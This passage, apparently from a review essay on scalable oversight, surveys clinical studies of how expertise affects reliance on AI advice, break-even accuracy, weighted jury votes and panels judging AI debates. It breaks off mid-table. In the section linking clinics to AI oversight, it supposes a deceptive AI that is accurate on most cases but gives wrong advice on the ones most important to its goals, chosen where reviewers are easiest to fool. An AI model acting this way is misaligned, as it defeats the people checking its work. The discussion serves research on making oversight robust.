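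This count doesn't show how much the studies differ. The nine with similar results include one in which both groups gained nine percentage points and another in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' scores. Researchers also define experts differently. Some compare specialists with students, while others compare doctors in the same specialty by years of practice.

The evidence on trust is a little more consistent. Four of five studies found that experts trusted AI advice less than non-experts did or thought it less helpful. Of ten studies that measured behaviour, five found that experts followed the advice less often and five found no clear relationship. Jackson and colleagues argue that expertise mainly affects how readily people accept advice. Whether accepting it makes them more accurate depends on how good they are compared with the AI.

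*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, also supports the idea that novices gain most. It describes a lung-nodule study with 18 readers, in which AI raised the sensitivity of those with under five years' experience to about the level of those with ten or more. But many of the experience groups in the reviewed studies had only one reader, so one unusually good or bad doctor could account for a group's result.

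### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

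| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was right, but a large difference when it was wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. Someone who copied every suggestion would have been right on 28 of the last 40 mammograms, or 70%. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced radiologists would average 62% on such a set and the very experienced ones 71%.

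These figures don't show whether the advice helped or harmed anyone overall because, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not measure how the radiologists performed without it. If the very experienced group would have got 50% of the wrongly labelled mammograms right unaided, the wrong suggestions lowered its accuracy on them by about five percentage points, compared with about 35 if it would have got 80% right.

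*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares readers at three levels of experience, though with only nine readers in total. They looked at the same 20 brain scans with and without AI annotations, some of which falsely marked an aneurysm. On the scans with false alarms, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the figure fell from 60% to 47%, while for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. These results are good evidence that experience can protect people from a false alarm, but each percentage comes from just 30 readings. They also don't show whether the same readers would notice an aneurysm that the AI had missed.

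### Does experience predict who benefits?

The largest study of differences among radiologists found that experience did not predict who would benefit from AI. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. For each of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung or a fracture, the radiologist gave a probability from 0 to 100. The researchers measured the error as the distance between this probability and a reference probability, and counted any reduction in error as the benefit of AI.

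The half of radiologists who benefited most from AI advice reduced their average error by 0.47 points, while the other half increased theirs by 0.36. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and having used AI tools before did not predict which half a radiologist would be in. When the researchers combined all three to predict who would gain more, the two predicted groups had almost identical gains, of 0.07 and 0.09 points.

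Unaided skill did not reliably predict the benefit of AI either. Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and the benefit of AI on another to avoid regression to the mean. If two radiologists are equally good but one has bad luck on the unaided X-rays, that radiologist will look weak at first and will then probably seem to improve with AI even if the AI does nothing. When Yu and colleagues used the same patients for both measurements, each extra point of unaided error appeared to add 0.36 points of benefit. With separate patients, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

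This is a reason to doubt claims that AI helps the weakest performers most if researchers identified those performers from the same cases they used to measure the benefit. It's less of a problem for studies that sort people by job title or years of practice. Yu and colleagues compared radiologists only with other radiologists, so their results don't rule out a difference between radiologists and students in how much AI helps them.

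The accuracy of the advice mattered much more than who received it. AI predictions within 20 points of the reference reduced radiologists' average error by 0.7 points, while predictions more than 80 points off increased it by 16.8 points.

### Dermatologists and primary care doctors

*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) compared specialists with generalists. Its main analysis covered 296 dermatologists and 350 primary care doctors, who each diagnosed ten photographs of skin disease. The doctors typed up to three possible diagnoses, saw an AI suggestion if it differed from theirs, and could then revise their answer. The AI was right 47% of the time.

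On the eight main diseases, the accuracy of doctors' leading diagnoses rose from 27% to 36% among dermatologists and from 13% to 22% among primary care doctors. Both groups gained nine percentage points, but this raised the dermatologists' accuracy by a third and the primary care doctors' by more than two thirds. Primary care doctors also gained more when a case counted as correct if any of the doctor's listed diagnoses was right, including an accepted AI suggestion. By that measure, accuracy rose from 37% to 60% among dermatologists and from 17% to 47% among primary care doctors. Whether the two groups benefited equally therefore depends on which measure matters for the task.

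Groh and colleagues also tested a version of the AI altered to be right 84% of the time. Primary care doctors using this version were four percentage points more accurate than dermatologists working alone, but with the ordinary version they were five points less accurate. An accurate enough adviser can therefore make a generalist more accurate than an unaided specialist, at least when the adviser is honest.

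Wrong suggestions did little harm in this study. They lowered the accuracy of leading diagnoses by 1.2 percentage points in each group, a drop that could be due to chance. Doctors replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. However, most of their leading diagnoses were already wrong, so they had few correct ones to replace. When none of their own diagnoses was right, dermatologists made the wrong suggestion their leading diagnosis 10% of the time, and primary care doctors did so 14% of the time.

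The advice also widened the gap between primary care doctors' accuracy on light and dark skin by five percentage points, even though the AI was about equally accurate on both. Dermatologists showed no clear sign of this effect. Groh and colleagues suggest that these generalists may not know which diagnoses they can rule out on dark skin, which would make the AI's suggestions less useful to them there.

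A small change to the interface affected diagnostic accuracy about as much as the advice did. The button for adopting the AI's suggestion as the leading diagnosis was at the top of the list for some doctors and at the bottom for others. Leading diagnoses were less accurate when the button was at the bottom, by 12 points for dermatologists and 7 points for primary care doctors. Specialists were apparently no less sensitive to button order than generalists.

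Doctors at different levels of expertise can gain about equally from AI advice that is always right. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) showed chest X-rays to 231 emergency physicians in Türkiye. Some of the X-rays had subtle signs of a collapsed lung. The researchers counted a case as caught if the doctor spotted the collapsed lung unaided or ordered a CT scan after seeing the AI's annotation.

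| Doctors | Caught unaided | Caught with AI |
|---|---|---|
| General practitioners | 50% | 80% |
| Emergency medicine residents | 58% | 90% |
| Emergency medicine specialists | 63% | 92% |

By this definition, a doctor's score could only rise after the advice, and a doctor who ordered a scan for every patient would have scored perfectly. The study therefore shows that specialists were as willing as generalists to act on a warning, but it doesn't show whether either group could recognise a false one.

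### Ear infections, from students to senior doctors

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, measured the effects of right and wrong advice at four levels of experience. 259 Swedish medical students and primary care doctors classified 21 photographs of eardrums as showing a normal ear, an acute infection or fluid without acute infection. They then saw the photographs again in a new order, with advice that the researchers had made up, which was right for 18 photographs and wrong for three.

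Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. Students gained 10 percentage points, doctors with up to five years' experience gained 12, and the two more experienced groups gained 11 each. This is one of the clearest cases of AI advice helping people with different levels of experience about equally.

In a study by Hedman and colleagues, the most experienced doctors' accuracy fell from 56% to 36% on the three photographs with wrong advice, the largest fall of any group. Students' accuracy fell from 35% to 17%. Experience did give some protection, because the experienced doctors lost 36% of the correct answers they began with and the students lost 51%. Hedman and colleagues go further and conclude that wrong suggestions did not mislead the most experienced doctors, partly because that group scored best on an index of automation bias, but the fall in their accuracy contradicts this.

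Overall, participants were no better at resisting wrong advice than at accepting right advice. When right advice contradicted a wrong answer, they switched to the right one in 784 of 1,530 cases (51%). When wrong advice contradicted a right answer, they gave it up in 174 of 322 cases (54%). One reason may be that the three photographs with wrong advice were harder. Without help, participants answered correctly 41% of the time on those, compared with 67% on the others. Some changes may also have come from answering twice, since participants abandoned a right answer 9% of the time even when the AI agreed with it.

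### Specialists who rejected right advice

Specialists can also fail by ignoring good advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) studied 22 doctors looking for cancer and precancerous changes in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the lower oesophagus changes. The doctors judged each video twice, once alone and once with an AI system that highlighted suspicious areas. The order varied between videos.

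| | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alone | 68% | 71% |
| Correct with AI | 75% | 74% |
| Kept a wrong answer despite right advice | 113 of 183 (62%) | 41 of 57 (72%) |
| Gave up a right answer after wrong advice | 15 of 52 (29%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |

The AI alone was right about 85% of the time, so both groups would have done better by accepting all its advice. The experts started out slightly more accurate, but the non-experts caught up because they accepted more corrections. The experts resisted right advice more than the non-experts did, but did not appear to be any better at resisting wrong advice.

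In a few cases, doctors switched from a correct answer to a wrong one although the AI's advice was correct. Such switches made up five of the 21 answers that experts changed when the advice was correct, compared with six of 76 for non-experts. The difference is statistically significant, but it is based on just 11 switches.

In interviews, doctors often couldn't explain why they had disregarded the AI, beyond saying that its advice "did not feel right". Experts were more confident than non-experts, even when they performed no better. But the study is a weak test of expertise because the two groups were similar in accuracy and background, with experts averaging 15 years of practice and non-experts ten. The paper describes four of the 22 doctors as experts, although the number of decisions it reports for experts would fit six.

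*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper contrast between trainees and fully trained clinicians. Twenty-one participants read notes on four real children and decided whether to refer each for an autism evaluation. For two of them, an AI system highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis.

| | Trainees | Trained clinicians |
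|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 65% | 68% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 11 of 16 (69%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 0 of 4 | 4 of 6 (67%) |

Leroy and colleagues interpret the results to mean that trainees followed the AI whatever it suggested, while trained clinicians resisted it even when it was right. The interaction between training and the correctness of the advice was statistically significant (*p* = 0.031), but only ten decisions involved wrong advice. If those decisions were independent and training made no difference, a split as uneven as 0 of 4 against 4 of 6 would still arise about 8% of the time.

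Wrong AI advice might strongly influence trainees even when the record states the diagnosis. In one of the children's records, the researchers had accidentally left a sentence stating that the child had autism, but the AI suggested the opposite. Three of the four trainees who assessed the case without AI got it right, while neither of the two who used AI did.

### How accurate does the advice have to be?

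These results can look contradictory because the benefit of advice depends on how often it is right. Suppose right advice raises a person's accuracy by *G* percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by *L*. If the advice is right in a share *p* of cases, the average change in accuracy is

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This is zero when *p* = *L*/(*G* + *L*), the break-even point. For example, a novice who gains 15 points from right advice and loses 40 from wrong advice needs it to be right 40/55, or 73%, of the time. A specialist who gains five and loses ten needs 10/15, or 67%. The specialist can therefore benefit from slightly worse advice, but has less to gain from very good advice:

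| Advice is right | Change for novice | Change for specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | −7 points | −1 point |
| 70% | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 75% | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| 90% | +9.5 | +3.5 |

The same two people could therefore produce any of the three results that Jackson and colleagues counted, depending on the AI system's accuracy. The novice would benefit more from a system that was right 90% of the time, both would benefit equally from one that was right 75% of the time, and only the specialist would benefit from one that was right 70% of the time.

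The ear-infection and Barrett's studies provide enough data to calculate break-even points for real clinicians:

| Group | Gain from right advice | Loss from wrong advice | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear infections: medical students | 14 points | 18 points | 56% |
| Ear infections: up to 5 years' experience | 17 | 16 | 48% |
| Ear infections: 6–10 years | 16 | 15 | 48% |
| Ear infections: 11 years or more | 16 | 20 | 56% |
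| Barrett's: non-experts | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Barrett's: experts | 5 | 10 | 68% |

Every group's break-even point was well below its AI system's actual accuracy of about 85%, which is why every group gained on average. The least and most experienced groups had the same break-even point in the ear-infection study, but in the Barrett's study it was higher for experts because they gained so little from right advice. The estimate for experts is rough because it includes only 42 decisions in which they received wrong advice. One more wrong answer among those decisions would raise their break-even point to 72%, and one fewer would lower it to 61%.

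Expertise affects the break-even point in two opposite ways. Suppose there are two possible answers and a person working alone is right in a share *a* of cases. The person accepts right advice that contradicts a wrong answer with probability *r*, and wrong advice that contradicts a right answer with probability *w*. Then *G* = (1 − *a*)*r* and *L* = *aw*. If *r* = *w*, the break-even point is *a*, so someone who can't tell good advice from bad benefits only if the AI is more accurate than they are.

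For example, a cardiologist who reads 85% of ECGs correctly and accepts half of the advice that contradicts them benefits only if the AI is right more than 85% of the time, while a student who is right 60% of the time needs it to be right more than 60% of the time. But if the cardiologist accepts half of the right corrections and only a tenth of the wrong ones, the break-even point falls to 53%. Specialists who are more accurate have fewer mistakes for the AI to correct, as happened with Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers when they improved with practice. Skill at spotting bad advice can make up for this, but the Barrett's experts showed little sign of that skill.

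The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. A hospital may accept several unnecessary biopsies to avoid missing one cancer, and an AI developer may accept many false alarms to avoid missing one act of sabotage. Each group would then need separate break-even points for advice that raises an alarm and advice that reassures.

### Trials of language models

Language models can discuss a whole case with a doctor, which makes them closer to the systems scalable oversight is concerned with. But doctors given access to one often do worse than the model alone. In the best-known randomised trial, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that physicians with GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* gives the 95% confidence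 interval for the doctors' improvement as −4 to 8 percentage points, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Jackson and colleagues list the trial among the studies that found no difference between experts and non-experts.

GPT-4 helped doctors more when they had to decide how to manage a patient. In a second trial, also described in *Calibrated Reliance*, 92 physicians worked through five cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes longer on each case. The two trials used different cases and scoring, so the difference between their results doesn't necessarily mean that AI helps more with treatment than with diagnosis.

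How doctors and AI work together may matter more than whether doctors have access to AI. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 70 clinicians in which the clinician and a customised GPT model each assessed the case independently. The model then summarised where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both views. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion before giving their own and 82% if they saw it afterwards, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources. The two orders did not differ significantly from each other or from the AI alone, which scored 90%. A summary of disagreements may help clinicians notice corrections they would otherwise miss.

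Novices can benefit from language models too. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, report that a language model improved students' reasoning in a randomised trial. However, comparing this result with a separate trial of doctors wouldn't establish which group gains more, because the cases, scoring and models may differ.

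Teaching people about AI may not be enough to protect them from its mistakes. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Sánchez also describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors' unaided detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. The study only compared results before and after, so something else may have caused the fall. If AI was the cause, an organisation that relies on specialists to catch its AI system's mistakes could gradually lose the skill it depends on.

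### From clinics to AI oversight

The medical evidence gives developers good reason not to assume that seniority protects doctors from bad AI advice. Very experienced radiologists resisted false aneurysm alarms, but experienced doctors in the mammography and ear-infection studies did much worse when the advice was wrong. Showing clinicians heatmaps or other explanations has not reliably solved this problem.

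Some of these studies also resemble oversight because the AI was more accurate than everyone it advised. In the ear-infection study, the AI was right on 86% of the photographs and the most experienced doctors on 69%, but nobody simply deferred to it. Specialists supervising a more capable AI may likewise reject many of its right answers.

The largest difference from oversight is that the advice in these studies was not adversarial. Researchers usually either used a real system's ordinary mistakes or decided in advance which cases would have wrong advice. Neither method tailored the wrong advice to what each doctor would fail to notice. A deceptive AI system could give correct advice on 950 of 1,000 cases and wrong advice on the 50 that matter most to its goals. Its average accuracy of 95% would be far above the break-even point of any group in these studies, but on those 50 cases the novice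 in the earlier example would be 40 percentage points less accurate than without advice, and the specialist 10 points less accurate. The actual losses may be larger, since the system could choose cases where it expects its reviewers to be easiest to fool.

These clinicians also had only one adviser, as a judge does in consultancy. Debate adds an opponent, who might be particularly useful to generalists who can understand a correction but wouldn't have thought of it themselves. The clinical studies can't show how large this benefit would be, or whether an opponent could persuade specialists to accept correct advice they now reject.

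Medical researchers can also check who was right, as they did with tissue samples in the Barrett's study and CT scans in the collapsed-lung study. A hospital can therefore calculate a break-even point for its own staff, but a developer can do so only on tasks with known answers.

Even people who see the outcome may not learn to distrust bad advice. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 doctors to decide whether to give an experimental drug to 60 fictional patients. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups. After each decision, the doctor immediately saw whether the patient had recovered.

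The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50. An earlier version with members of the public found the same pattern, so medical training did not prevent the mistake. In a second experiment, doctors failed to realise that the drug had no effect.

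Vinas and colleagues suggest that trusting the labels affected which evidence the doctors saw. The doctors treated fewer patients in the low-sensitivity group, so they saw fewer recoveries after treatment there, which seemed to confirm the label. Reviewers of AI outputs could make the same mistake if they inspect mainly the outputs that an automated filter flags as suspicious. They would keep finding problems among the flagged outputs and few elsewhere, even if the filter were no better than chance. To test the filter, they would also need to inspect a random sample of the outputs it had passed.

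## Can judges of unequal skill be combined into one reliable judge?

Clinicians at every level of experience accept some wrong advice, but they don't all accept it on the same cases. A developer might therefore get more reliable verdicts by combining several imperfect judges than by relying on any one of them. Whether this works depends on how the developer combines their verdicts and how much it knows about each judge.

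### The jury theorem with unequal voters

The classic argument for panels is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is right. If every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, the accuracy of a majority vote rises toward 100% as the group grows. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) describe the optimistic message of such results as "crowds are wise", meaning that many people voting together tend to outperform a few people or one.

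A group that outperforms its average member can still do worse than its best member. If a cardiologist reads 90% of ECGs correctly and two students each read 60% correctly, their majority vote is right 79.2% of the time. The cardiologist and at least one student are right in 0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) = 75.6% of cases, and only the two students are right in another 0.1 × 0.6² = 3.6%. Giving the students equal votes therefore more than doubles the error rate. If more students join, the majority doesn't become as accurate as the cardiologist until there are 32 students.

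Nitzan and Paroush found the best way to count such votes in 1982. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, state the rule as follows. Let *x*<sub>i</sub> be +1 if judge *i* votes for one answer and −1 for the other, and let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the probability that this judge is right. The panel's verdict is the sign of

Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub>, with *w*<sub>i</sub> = log(*p*<sub>i</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)).

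The weights come from Bayes' rule. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, a cardiologist's vote for a heart attack makes the odds nine to one in its favour, because the cardiologist is right nine times as often as wrong. Each student who votes for pericarditis divides those odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Five students reduce them to about 1.2 to one, which still favours the cardiologist, and a sixth brings them below one. The cardiologist therefore decides every case unless six students choose the other answer and none choose the cardiologist's. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into a sum of weights, 2.20 for the cardiologist and 0.41 for each student.

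| Students voting with the cardiologist | Simple majority | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79.2% | 90.0% |
| 6 | 79.3% | 90.1% |
| 20 | 86.1% | 92.3% |
| 100 | 98.2% | 98.8% |

With two students, the weighted vote always matches the cardiologist's opinion. Even six students add almost nothing, because they overrule the cardiologist only when they are unanimous. With 100 students, the choice between the two rules hardly matters, but few developers could afford 101 judgements per question.

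Weaker judges are more useful when there are several experts who might disagree. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) describes a panel of five whose simple majority is more accurate than its average member but not than its strongest members. It suggests giving the two strongest members a third of the vote each and the other three a ninth each. The two experts then decide whenever they agree, and the three novices break the tie when they don't. If the experts are right 90% of the time and the novices 60%, a simple majority is right 87.7% of the time and the weighted vote 92.7%.

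Berend and Kontorovich also proved that the error of the optimal vote becomes small if and only if the sum of (*p*<sub>i</sub> − ½)*w*<sub>i</sub> becomes large, so each judge's term measures how much that judge contributes to the panel's reliability. The cardiologist adds 0.88 to this sum and a student adds 0.04. By this measure, one cardiologist contributes as much as about 22 students, although the cardiologist's vote has only 5.4 times the weight of a student's.

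### The two conditions

The rule is optimal only if the developer knows each judge's accuracy and the judges err independently. (Berend and Kontorovich also assume that the two answers are equally likely in advance, but a developer can usually estimate how common each answer is and adjust for it.)

Suppose a developer gives each judge a test of 20 questions with known answers, and one judge gets 18 right. That score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 68% to 99%, so the judge's vote should count for somewhere between two and 11 students. A judge who gets all 20 right receives infinite weight under the formula and would overrule everyone else. Berend and Kontorovich therefore analyse a cruder weight for short tests, the judge's score minus one half. This weight is always finite, but it is too low for an outstanding expert. A judge who is right 99.9% of the time should count for about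 17 students but counts for only five.

Approximate weights can still greatly improve on equal ones. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* studies weights based on true competence plus random measurement error and concludes that they can correct for incompetence in almost any group of voters. This works partly because a judge who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote counts for the other side. On a question that novices get right only 40% of the time, like the one that led a large pool to the wrong answer, a novice's vote for one answer would become evidence for the other. However, the developer would need to recognize such a question, and a novice who is right 60% of the time on average would look like a useful judge.

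Independent errors are harder to get because all the judges of a debate read the same transcript. Suppose each judge has a 70% chance of being right in four debates out of five, but only a 20% chance in the fifth, which contains a clever lie. Their average accuracy is 60%. If their errors were independent across all debates, a panel of 101 would be right about 98% of the time. But the majority is almost always right in the ordinary debates and almost always wrong in those with a clever lie, so the panel's accuracy levels off at 80% however many judges are added.

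In a 2016 working-paper version of *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that voters' independence and competence are fundamentally in tension. The theorem needs both conditions to hold together. In this example, the judges err independently within each kind of debate, but they aren't competent in every kind. They are competent on average across all debates, but their errors are then no longer independent.

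### Estimating skill from agreement

Developers often have no answer key for testing their judges. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate judges' skill without one. According to *Learning Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions using Spectral Decompositions* (2013), their model was meant for clinicians who reach different diagnoses from the same medical chart. It gives each clinician a table of probabilities, one for every combination of true and stated diagnosis, so it can represent someone who rarely misses a heart attack but often reports one that isn't there.

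It may seem impossible to measure accuracy without knowing the truth. But judges who are often right must often agree with one another, and three judges are enough to work out who is responsible for the agreement. Assume each judge is equally accurate on both answers, and write *a*<sub>i</sub> = 2*p*<sub>i</sub> − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. If errors are independent, the share of cases where judges *i* and *j* agree minus the share where they disagree is

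*c*<sub>ij</sub> = *a*<sub>i</sub>*a*<sub>j</sub>.

With three judges, *c*₁₂*c*₁₃/*c*₂₃ = *a*₁², which depends only on the first judge's skill. Bonald and Combes (2016) build the method in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* on such triplets and prove that no other method can estimate reliability substantially better in the worst case.

In the earlier example, the cardiologist agrees with each student on 58% of ECGs, so *c* = 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16. The students agree with each other on 52%, so *c* = 0.04. The cardiologist's skill is then √(0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04) = 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation for a student gives a skill of 0.2, or 60% accuracy. The developer can work out everyone's accuracy this way without reading any ECGs, but has to assume that the judges are better than chance overall, because a group that was wrong as often as this one is right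 would produce the same pattern of agreement.

Dawid and Skene's method starts with provisional answers, for example from a majority vote, and scores each judge against them. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to judges who scored well, and scores the judges again. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing. This is an example of expectation–maximisation (EM), a general way of fitting a model when some of the data are missing. Here the missing data are the right answers.

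Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, extended the method to medical images. They simulated one expert radiologist and seven novices labelling 2,115 suspicious areas on mammograms, which biopsies had already shown to be cancerous or harmless. They evaluated the results by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen cancer receives a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless area. Majority voting reached 0.872 and their method reached 0.967. The algorithm inferred which radiologist to trust from the labels, with some help from measurements of each image.

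The gain nearly disappeared with real radiologists. Four of them had rated 75 lesions on breast scans, and the estimated labels reached an AUC of 0.944, compared with 0.937 for majority voting. These four may have been closer in skill than the eight simulated ones. The simulation also generated independent errors, and Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not independent. They give the example of an advanced cancer, which is so easy to see that almost every radiologist labels it correctly.

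### When shared errors defeat the method

Easy cases make judges look slightly more accurate than they are, but shared mistakes can reverse the judges' ranking. Suppose the two students learned from the same faulty textbook. Each is still right on 60% of ECGs, but they now agree with each other on 90%, with both right on 55% and both wrong on 35%, while each still agrees with the cardiologist on 58%.

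| | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate with the shared textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | 90% | 90% | 59% |
| Each student | 60% | 60% | 95% |

The method counts the students' agreement as evidence that both are usually right, and the cardiologist's dissent as evidence of incompetence. With these estimates, the students decide whenever they agree, so the panel is right on only 64% of cases, while the cardiologist alone would be right on 90%. More ECGs would make the estimates more precise but not more accurate.

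Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, warn that the Dawid–Skene method can lose accuracy when its assumptions are wrong, whereas majority voting is more robust. In the textbook example, though, a simple majority would also be right only 64% of the time. A developer can detect the problem by including some questions with known answers, and wouldn't need many to notice that two judges with estimated accuracies of 95% are getting four in ten wrong.

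A judge's skill also varies between kinds of question, which a single reliability score would hide. *Spectral Clustering for Crowdsourcing with Inherently Distinct Task Types* (2023) extends the model to two types of task and gives each person a separate reliability for each type.

Judges could also rate one another. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models people who estimate an expert's competence from how often they expect to agree with that expert. A student who does this would estimate the cardiologist's accuracy at only 58% and a fellow student's at 52%, because the student's own mistakes cause disagreement with both. Weights based on those estimates would still rank the cardiologist higher, with about four times a student's weight instead of 5.4 times. But if the students shared a textbook, they would tend to make the same mistakes, so each would think the other nearly perfect and rank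 the cardiologist lower.

### People voting and talking after a debate

Carro and colleagues ran the most direct test of panels as debate judges. Their 507 human participants gave an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100 before and after a debate or consultancy on unfamiliar science. Most judged alone, but in two conditions, participants who had read a debate discussed it in a chat room and gave a third answer.

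| Protocol | Right before | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Debate, confidence-weighted vote of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
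| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The gains for individual debate and for both kinds of voting were statistically significant (*p* = 0.028 in each case), and the others were not. Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone, 19 of the 54 who started with the wrong answer corrected it, while only four of the 38 who started with the right answer abandoned it. In consultancy, people switched at about the same rate in both directions, with 16 of 39 correcting a wrong answer and 18 of 41 abandoning a right one. Yet average confidence rose more in consultancy, from 57 to 73, than in debate, from 58 to 68. However, the debate group started with lower accuracy, and the difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could be due to chance.

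Confidence-weighted voting produced the highest accuracy, but this is weaker evidence for panels than it appears. The researchers formed the 72 groups of three afterwards, from people who had happened to read the same debate in different parts of the study, so no panel ever met to vote. Overall, individual judges were right about 59% of the time after the debate. The jury theorem predicts that three independent judges of that quality would produce a correct majority 63% of the time, which is almost exactly what the groups achieved, but that is an improvement of about four percentage points over a single judge. The much larger rise from 43% to 62.5% is mostly the effect of debate. Voting exaggerates that effect because it lowers a group's accuracy when its members are right less than half the time and raises it when they are right more than half the time.

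Weighting votes by confidence added very little. It produced 47 correct verdicts out of 72, compared with 45 for a simple majority, and it had already been ahead by two before the debate. With so few groups, the true accuracy of either method could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. The weighting was also mild. Each vote counted in proportion to the judge's stated confidence, so a judge at 90% had one and a half times the influence of a judge at 60%. If those figures were real accuracies, the optimal rule would give the first judge more than five times as much influence as the second. Under the proportional rule, one judge in a group could overrule the other two only if that judge's stated confidence was higher than theirs added together.

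A panel's verdict depended most on the beliefs its members started with. In half of the groups, at least two members held the true general belief about the topic, and these groups reached 83% accuracy by majority vote after the debate. Groups in which at least two members held the false belief improved from 19% to 42%, but were still wrong more often than right. The researchers used confidence as a substitute for expertise. Their judges differed in belief and confidence, but none had certified expertise in the subject, so the study can't show what happens when a specialist sits with novices.

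Discussion among people made almost no difference to accuracy. Small groups talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. One likely reason accuracy didn't improve is that everyone had read the same debate and nobody knew the subject, so they had little new information to share. In the mixed groups, each person talked with two AI models that argued for opposite statements, which was close to a second debate. Accuracy rose by three points, which could be due to chance.

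### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also tested panels of three and seven AI judges. Because the models already knew many of the answers, they instructed some judges to hold the true general belief and others the false one. The true belief had a majority of one in half of the panels, and the false belief had a majority of one in the rest. A panel that followed its majority would therefore be right about half the time.

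Panels made up entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 usually voted for the belief that most members had been given. With three judges, the majority vote after the debate was right 95% of the time when most members had been given the true belief, and 12% when most had been given the false one. Average accuracy was 54% with three judges and 56% with seven, a difference that could be due to chance. The extra copies added few independent votes because they made the same mistakes as the others who shared their belief.

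Discussion then led the uniform panels to conform. In panels of three, 25% of judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When panels had to reach a consensus, 54% of minority judges gave way and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Accuracy fell most, from 93% to 82%, in panels where most judges held the true belief.

Without a consensus requirement, minority judges with the true belief gave up a correct answer somewhat more often than minority judges with the false belief adopted one (26% against 18%). Yet the judges with the true belief were slightly more confident on average. Carro and colleagues suggest that false positions may have been more persuasive, or that the instructions to believe them may have had a stronger effect. Either explanation would be a problem for the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling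 one convincingly, but the difference could also be due to chance.

Diverse panels improved through discussion. These mixed five models from three companies and gave each judge an invented demographic background.

| Accuracy | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
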